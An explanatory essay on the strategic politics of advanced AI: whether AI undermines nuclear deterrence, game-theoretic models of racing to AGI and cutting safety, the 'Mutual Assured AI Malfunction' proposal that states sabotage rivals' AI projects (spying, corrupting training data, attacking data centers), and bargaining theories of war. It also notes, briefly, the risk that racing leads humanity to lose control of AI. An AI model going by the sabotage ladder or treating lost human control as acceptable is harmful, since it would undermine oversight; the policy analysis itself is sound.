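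Disabling the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defense system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

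James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a state threatened by better missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, and that even a superintelligence could not predict which plan a general will choose by flipping a coin in private. He answers the objection that AI might control the minds of a country's leaders by saying that the country would then have worse problems than nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a related argument from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may be more useful for deceiving an enemy than for seeing through its deceptions.

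The best opposing argument is that AI could make it affordable to disarm a nuclear power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that this has always been too expensive, but argues that by the mid-2030s automated research might cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country with the best AI. That country could then deploy large numbers of radar satellites and missile interceptors in space, while its rival paid the old price for every new missile. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for a leader to order.

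The figures offered for this do not fully support the conclusion. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, between a third and a half of the original costs would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about two thirds to four fifths. That could happen, since some production spending pays for office work and many parts are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. But in Pimpale's illustration, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold drop, an interceptor would still cost as much as the $1 million missile it has to stop. A much richer country might accept that price, but its advantage would come from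 its wealth.

Timing could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. Many countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads or building decoy trucks, are simple and do not require the best AI. New satellites and interceptors would also be visible years in advance. But if the state with better AI only had to run it on intelligence it had already collected, its rival might not notice that its missiles were exposed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider very fast AI progress the main development that could change their conclusion. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary security, because a state without comparable AI will eventually fall behind in protecting them.

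On the present evidence, a government with well-hidden nuclear forces could probably still deter an invasion by a rival with better AI, unless AI progress became extremely fast. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

Nuclear weapons would do less to deter the reckless actor. Three of the five owners are companies, which have no nuclear weapons and would depend on a government to retaliate for them. Few governments would start a nuclear war because someone had hacked a company's data center. They may also have no target if the attacker is a small group or leaves no trace. Fearon himself expects AI's greater danger to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction.

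Some recklessness is an advantage in a nuclear standoff, even between governments. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win because it cares more about the outcome or because it worries less about disaster. A reckless government might therefore take a disputed island from a cautious one. It would find it much harder to take the cautious government's capital, because the defender would accept almost any risk to keep it.

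## Racing for a lead and threatening to sabotage rivals

Defenses and threats of retaliation don't stop a rival from developing its AI further. An owner that doubts these measures will protect it for long can try to stay ahead or disrupt the rival's AI project before it matures. Even an owner with perfectly obedient AI and no wish to attack anyone might do either.

### Why a peaceful owner might race

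Suppose A wants only to be left alone, and its rival B doubles its stock of AI chips. B's AI could use them to find and repair flaws in B's own software, or to find flaws in A's. A can't tell which, so it buys more chips too. B then worries about A for the same reason and buys again. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that the problem is worse when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

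Defensive work in AI is hard to distinguish from offensive work because finding a flaw to repair it is nearly the same task as finding one to exploit it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI. Rivals may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

It doesn't reassure A that B's AI is obedient, because it will obey whoever happens to be running B next year.

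Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends on the payoffs, and models of the race produce different results under different assumptions about safety, timing and what happens to the loser.

### Cutting safety to go faster

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known early model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

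Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So it will cut safety and win if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front therefore can't afford more safety than Δ/*e*.

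| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the race is safer when the leading team is further ahead and when the teams are less hostile to each other. They also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Giving teams more information about each other's capabilities can too, because teams skimp most on safety when they know they are nearly tied. A plan that depends on rivals watching each other could therefore make the race more dangerous.

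Even if every owner's AI is aligned and won't turn on people, safety could still require testing whether a military AI mistakes an exercise for an attack, or keeping a person in charge of launch decisions. An owner in a hurry can skip these steps. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also worry that weaker nuclear states might hand launch decisions to AI.

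### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues object that this model doesn't explain why teams invest in the race at all. In their own model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk and so produces a riskier AGI. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a payoff *B*, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

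They find that both countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

In a simplified version of the game, a country that accelerates alone is certain to build AGI first, and otherwise each country has an even chance. A risky AGI reduces each country's payoff by *C*, whoever builds it. The last two columns use *A* = 10 and *B* = 2.

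| What happens | Payoff to one country | If *C* = 3 | If *C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | *A* − *C* | 7 | 4 |
| Only its rival accelerates | *B* − *C* | −1 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *C* | 3 | 0 |

When *C* is 3, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 6, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it gets a payoff of 6 instead of 4. The better response to a rival that holds back changes at *C* = (*A* − *B*)/2, which is 4 here. This threshold is only half the gap between first and second place because a country that also holds back already has an even chance of being first.

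Holding back still requires trust, since a country that does so alone gets −4. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than 4/*C*. That is 67 percent when *C* is 6 and 20 percent when *C* is 20, so a worse possible disaster makes it easier for both countries to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

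### A disaster that drops out of the decision

The finance researcher David Tan argues nearly the opposite in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), where he concludes that making the disaster worse does not slow the race. His game starts later, when two players are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does.

In the simplest case, the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the AGI turns out to be aligned, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The payoffs are:

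Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The follower wins nothing but suffers just as much if the leader's AGI causes a catastrophe. A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal:

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = −(1 − π)*D*

The same disaster term is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving π*V* = *I*. If the prize *V* is worth more than *I*/π, both players want to deploy first, however large *D* is.

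Suppose the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, and the prize is worth 100.

| Cost of the disaster (*D*) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose less. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With a disaster cost of 1,000, this threshold is 262.5. The players will race for any prize worth more than 12.5, so for prizes between 12.5 and 262.5 they deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the disaster costs 10,000, the range still starts at 12.5 but extends to 2,512.5.

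Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a player who waits is safe as long as nobody strikes. The follower's payoff is then zero, and the equation becomes

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

where π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. The disaster term has nothing to cancel against. A strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, so the more destructive the war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify starting it.

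The AGI race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. The gain from leading then increases by *D*, the harm from a disaster, times the difference between the two chances of alignment. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, and *D* is 1,000, the gain rises from 70 to 170. An accident that raised everyone's estimate of *D* would then make both players race harder, each believing it was protecting the world from the other. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a smaller AI disaster, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

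### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Tan's equation compares leading with following, but omits the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth zero, and that the rival will deploy with probability *r* if the first player waits. When the disaster costs 1,000, waiting is worth −200*r* and deploying is still worth −130, so deploying is better only if *r* is above 65 percent. When the disaster costs 10,000, *r* has to be above 96.5 percent. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant to the decision only if the rival is certain to deploy. Otherwise, a worse disaster gives the first player more reason to wait.

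This explains most of the disagreement between the two models. Tan notes that the RAND game concerns the choice before a race begins, while his model takes the rival's acceleration as given.

More owners make it more likely that somebody will deploy. If each of four rivals has an independent 30 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 76 percent. That is high enough to make a fifth owner deploy when the loss from the disaster is 1,000, even though each rival alone is unlikely to deploy.

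In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the assumption that a country's rivals will race whatever it does. They argue that a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, so the assumption can be self-fulfilling. In their view, no race to AGI between countries was yet under way in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to download.

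Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government bent on winning a race would be unlikely to do. American rhetoric is more competitive than this policy. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies act more as if they are in a race than governments do. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. Tan's assumption may therefore fit the three companies in the running example better than the two governments.

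His other main assumption is that the loser gets nothing. If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, the players start racing at

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

In the example, a follower's share of 30 percent raises the prize needed to start a race from 12.5 to 31.25. A share of 45 percent raises it to 125, so a prize of 100 would no longer start one. The short leads between today's developers suggest that second place would be worth something. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state could steal a leader's model, because AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable states.

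On these grounds, they assign a payoff of 3 to racing alone, the same as to mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But they also assign 1 to both sides racing and 0 to holding back alone. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends mainly on the claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, and much less on the reduced value of winning.

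### When the disaster is a war

If every owner's AI is aligned, Tan's π equals 1, so the disaster term is zero and there is no suicide region. Owners race whenever the prize is worth more than the cost of deploying, and the AI itself causes no catastrophe.

A war could still cause one, but a war rarely hurts both sides equally. Suppose that deploying leads to war with probability *w*, and that the war costs the leader *D*<sub>L</sub> and the follower *D*<sub>F</sub>. Ignoring any damage to the prize, it is better to lead if

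*V* − *I* > *w*(*D*<sub>L</sub> − *D*<sub>F</sub>)

The losses from war cancel out only if they are the same for the leader and the follower. With a prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and a 20 percent chance of war, an owner should hold back if the leader would lose 1,000 in a war and the follower 400. Being first would gain the owner 90 after the deployment cost, but would add 120 (20 percent of the 600 difference) to its expected loss from war. If the follower would lose more, perhaps because the leader has better weapons, the threat of war is another reason to be first.

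Warnings that a war would be terrible for everyone have little effect on an owner that is certain its rival will deploy anyway, but a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys first can deter that owner from racing.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Liability is one way to impose such a cost. Tan proposes that an owner post a large sum before deploying its AGI, either as a bond or in an account the owner does not control. The owner would lose the money if it deployed the AGI without an independent safety certificate. This would apply whether or not a disaster followed, because a penalty payable only after human extinction would deter nobody.

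Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared equally about both players. In the example, this is 2,000, or 20 times the value of the prize. He accepts that nobody could post a sum worth twice the losses from global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive.

The required deposit may be smaller. In Tan's formula, an owner pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, but under his proposal, an owner loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. A certain loss of 400 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 2,000. A penalty of 70 would be enough just to remove the gain from leading. Even with these smaller sums, someone would have to hold the money and issue the certificates, and the five owners have no authority above them.

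Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. He derives the follower's share that would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together:

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

In the example, this is 200/410, or about 49 percent. When the loss from a disaster would be much larger than the cost of deploying, the two players have to split the prize almost equally. Such a treaty would also help aligned owners, because a nearly equal split gives them little reason to race. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could also stop paying it.

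In Tan's account, monitoring can slow a race or speed it up. An owner can take its time if it sees that its rival is years from AGI, but may rush out whatever it has if it sees that the rival is a month away. The second case resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about teams that know they are close. Tan therefore wants monitoring combined with a shared prize.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

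Rivals can also set the leader back by attacking its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can already do this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

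"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Aligned AI removes the danger of losing control but makes domination by the rival more likely.

The attacks form a ladder:

| Step | Examples |
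|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Bribing or blackmailing insiders, corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

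Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because the lower steps offer so many options. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a developer may not realize that someone is interfering.

They expect restraint because a project of this size is hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an enemy could still use insiders, hack the computers or attack during construction. A state that expects to lose its project has little reason to begin it. The chance of losing it also grows with the number of rivals, because any one of them could disable it. If each of four rivals has an independent 40 percent chance of disabling the project, the chance that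 at least one succeeds is 87 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence, as its name suggests. But nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, whereas MAIM works mainly by denial, because states threaten to make a rival's project fail. The threat of wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder adds some punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to maintain this standoff. They want states to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and what form it would take, and to build large data centers far from cities. They also want states to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets. States would also agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Hendrycks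 and colleagues intend the standoff to give states time to arrange something better, not to last for decades.

MAIM is a plan for states, so the three companies among the five owners would have to rely on their governments to threaten sabotage for them. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from reckless actors rather than rely on deterring them.

### Whether rivals can see enough

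A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this will be difficult to determine. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than its American competitors, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone can respond, and a rival state would have to watch at least a dozen American labs. Spying also causes tension, because an agent who checks how advanced a model is may also steal it.

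A state may miss a rival's breakthrough and find that the rival has become dominant, or it may mistake a harmless cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it. If each of four rivals has an independent 5 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack is about 19 percent a year. Either side may also attack first because it expects the other to attack its project.

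Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway, and that MAIM's inspections and warnings would reduce the confusion. They also expect the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act.

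This reply is persuasive about the source of the danger but weaker as a defense of the plan, because the inspections do not exist yet. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, David Abecassis finds the argument circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. He thinks threatening other assets could solve this problem, though he expects states to resist such blackmail.

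### Where to draw the line

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that American progress had gone too far. A developer could approach any limit in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. The MIRI essay adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can greatly improve a model after training it.

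Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves, but they argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require "reasonable" behavior are also vague but still affect what people do.

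The comparison with a cyberattack is loose, because everyone can see when a country's power grid has failed, while an AI research fleet's independence is a matter of degree and is hidden inside a private building. If people's part in a lab's research shrinks by a few percent a month, a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell which month the line was crossed. The MIRI essay therefore favors an earlier limit on something easier to count, such as advanced chip production or the amount of computing power in one place. Such a limit would also hold back much harmless AI.

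### Whether delay is enough

A sabotaged developer can often recover, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the role-playing exercises about an AI race that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress, only more slowly.

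According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a related problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

The strength of this objection depends on how reliable sabotage is. Suppose an owner with aligned AI can spend 10 on a project to win a prize worth 100. If the only penalty is losing the project, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If the prize is worth 1,000, sabotage has to be more than 99 percent reliable to deter the owner. If successful sabotage is followed by a punishment that inflicts a further loss of 100, the threshold for the prize of 100 falls to 45 percent. But that punishment might be an attack on ports or power stations, which is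 much more likely to start a war than sabotaging the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know what it intended. Delay could also matter more than the critics allow. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sabotage that sets a leader back six months can remove a six-month lead, but only if the leader does not set the follower back just as far. In the exercises, both sides set each other back equally.

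Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to become less effective over time. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to build systems more capable than today's best without enormous data centers, which will leave fewer obvious targets. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a few years of delay could give people time to find better protections.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

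A country whose AI project is sabotaged may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders think so, they will not believe its threats of sabotage. Most people also regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. The United States could take advantage of this by fortifying its projects and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

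Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes. They also think the escalation ladder makes war less likely, because a state can show its alarm with a small cyberattack long before it considers missiles.

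Better computer security could remove the lower steps of that ladder. If AI helps developers fix nearly all the flaws in their systems, as Buterin hopes, a rival may no longer be able to hack a project or secretly interfere with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that missiles might then be the only option left. Software that protects owners from a surprise cyberattack would therefore make MAIM more dangerous, and owners who want to keep the standoff would have to deliberately leave some of their systems exposed.

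### How likely a preventive attack is

States have often considered stopping a rival's weapons program by force. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, has no nuclear weapons to respond with.

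In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and conclude that such a war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM mainly concerns a follower that attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, followers have at least as much to fear from a leader that has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly as the leader has from them. That leader would also know more about what AGI can do, and might have better means of attack.

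Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They add that states did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan increases the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

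The "triple risk" in the paper's title is that a country that joins the race may lose it, start a war, or help cause humanity to lose control of AI. If every owner's AI is aligned, the third risk is gone for the moment. It could return with each new generation, because racing leaves owners less time to check that the next system is as obedient as the last.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that do not depend on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) relies mainly on resilience, inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that prepared itself to withstand being second would raise the follower's payoff in Tan's equation. This would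 weaken the reason to race, as sharing the prize does, but without requiring the winner to keep a promise.

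## Why well-advised rivals might still fight

Wars destroy things the two sides could have shared, which is the basis for a hopeful argument about a world of obedient AIs. Every owner would have a superhuman adviser that would warn of any disaster it foresaw before carrying out an order. If fighting would be a disaster and some agreement would leave everyone better off, all the owners should hear the same advice and take the agreement.

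Good advice would remove some causes of war. Leaders have overrated their soldiers' courage, listened only to people who agreed with them, and misjudged what new weapons could do. An AI adviser could correct such mistakes if its owner listens, but two owners who make no mistakes may still fight.

### The deals that beat war

The political scientist James Fearon stated the puzzle precisely in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A and B both claim something worth 100, such as a region full of chip factories. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning it all, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 to war.

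More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 20 in this example.

An explanation of war between rational rivals has to show what kept them from a deal that both would prefer to fighting, and several familiar explanations don't. A government may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but a deal would still be better for it. The absence of a world government explains why nobody stops a war, but not why the two sides want one.

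Fearon makes three assumptions. First, both sides know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so neither would prefer a coin toss between 0 and 100 to a certain 50. He thinks few leaders have been gamblers of this kind, though Hitler may have been one. Third, the sides can divide the prize in any proportion.

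### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning. Fighting then seems worth 60 to each, and no split of 100 gives both of them 60. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 120 percent.

Two rational sides with the same information would make the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, one must know something the other doesn't. If they shared what they knew, they would reach a deal, but each may have good reasons to keep quiet or lie.

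Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese strength, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

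An owner whose AI had secretly broken into a rival's missile-control network would face the same problem. The owner could demand a better deal if the rival knew about the break-in, but the rival would fix the vulnerability as soon as it found out. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that such an attack had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

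A side can also be uncertain about how much its rival minds a war. Suppose A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. A can demand 60, which B will accept either way, or 80, which B will accept only if war would cost it 30. If A thinks the higher cost is 70 percent likely and values going to war at 40, demanding 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 on average, which is more than the certain 60. A perfect adviser would therefore recommend demanding 80, despite the 30 percent chance of war.

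B could announce that a war would do it little harm, but it would want A to believe that whether or not it was true. German leaders dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914 partly because they expected Russia to bluster. A government can make a warning more convincing by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, but such a step may itself bring war closer.

AI might make honest disclosure easier. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report back only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain. This way, one side could prove its strength without revealing the secret weapon behind it.

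Inspecting a rival's AI to learn whether the rival would fight works best if the AI acts on its own preferences. If the AI is obedient, inspection would show that it follows orders, but not what orders it will be given. Those depend on the rival's president or chief executive. An AI that has worked for that leader for years might know how willing they are to fight, but it might also know too many other secrets for the rival to let anyone examine it.

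More information does not always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for long wars, since each side usually learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

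### When one side is getting weaker

Suppose A and B know everything about each other, including that A's chance of winning a war will soon fall from 50 percent to 20 percent because B's AI is improving faster. Once that happens, B could get 80 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and A can expect at most 30. Fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A, so A attacks.

Both would be better off if B gave A 45 forever. B would get 55, compared with 40 from a war today. But once B is stronger, it will have a reason to demand more, and A knows this. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. A fights now, even if it doesn't expect B to attack, because it would otherwise have to accept a worse peace later.

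Powell states more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the surplus is 20, the combined cost of war.

| A's chance of winning falls from 50% to | Most that A can expect later | Value to A of fighting now | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 40 | No |
| 30% | 40 | 40 | Indifferent |
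| 20% | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| 5% | 15 | 40 | Yes |

The condition assumes that neither side can bind itself to a future division, that a war settles the matter for good, and that both sides see the shift coming. It also assumes that both sides care a great deal about the future, because otherwise B could avoid war by giving A a larger share before the shift.

Suppose A values a benefit next year at 95 percent of the same benefit this year, so the first year accounts for 5 percent of the total value. If A's chance of winning falls by 30 points within that year, then even if B gave A everything during the year, peace would be worth only 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5 to A. That is less than the 40 it would get from attacking, so A attacks. If the same fall takes ten years, at three points a year, B has time to compensate A, and a deal better than war exists every year.

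### What fast AI progress does to the bargain

Fast AI progress could turn the ten-year decline into the one-year decline. It could also make early concessions less valuable. If AI is about to make the world economy many times larger, everything B can offer this year may be worth little compared with what A stands to lose later.

Less destructive wars would make the problem worse. If an owner thinks it can disable a rival through software, with few deaths, each side may seem likely to lose only 2 from fighting instead of 10. The bargaining range then shrinks to between 48 and 52, and A will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than four points.

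Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If each side would lose 40 by fighting, war is worth only 10 to A today. Even after its chance of winning fell to 20 percent, A could still expect a deal worth up to 60, so it would have no reason to attack now. But suppose A believes that B's AI will soon make A's nuclear forces useless and let B win with certainty and without losses. A would then expect to get nothing later, so even a war worth 10 would be better. A belief that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence in five years could therefore cause a war now, even if the belief is false.

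In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what it will be able to do and rivals may miscalculate. If so, faster progress might be safer. This argument makes sense if uncertainty is the main cause of war, but faster progress makes the danger worse if the main cause is shifting power.

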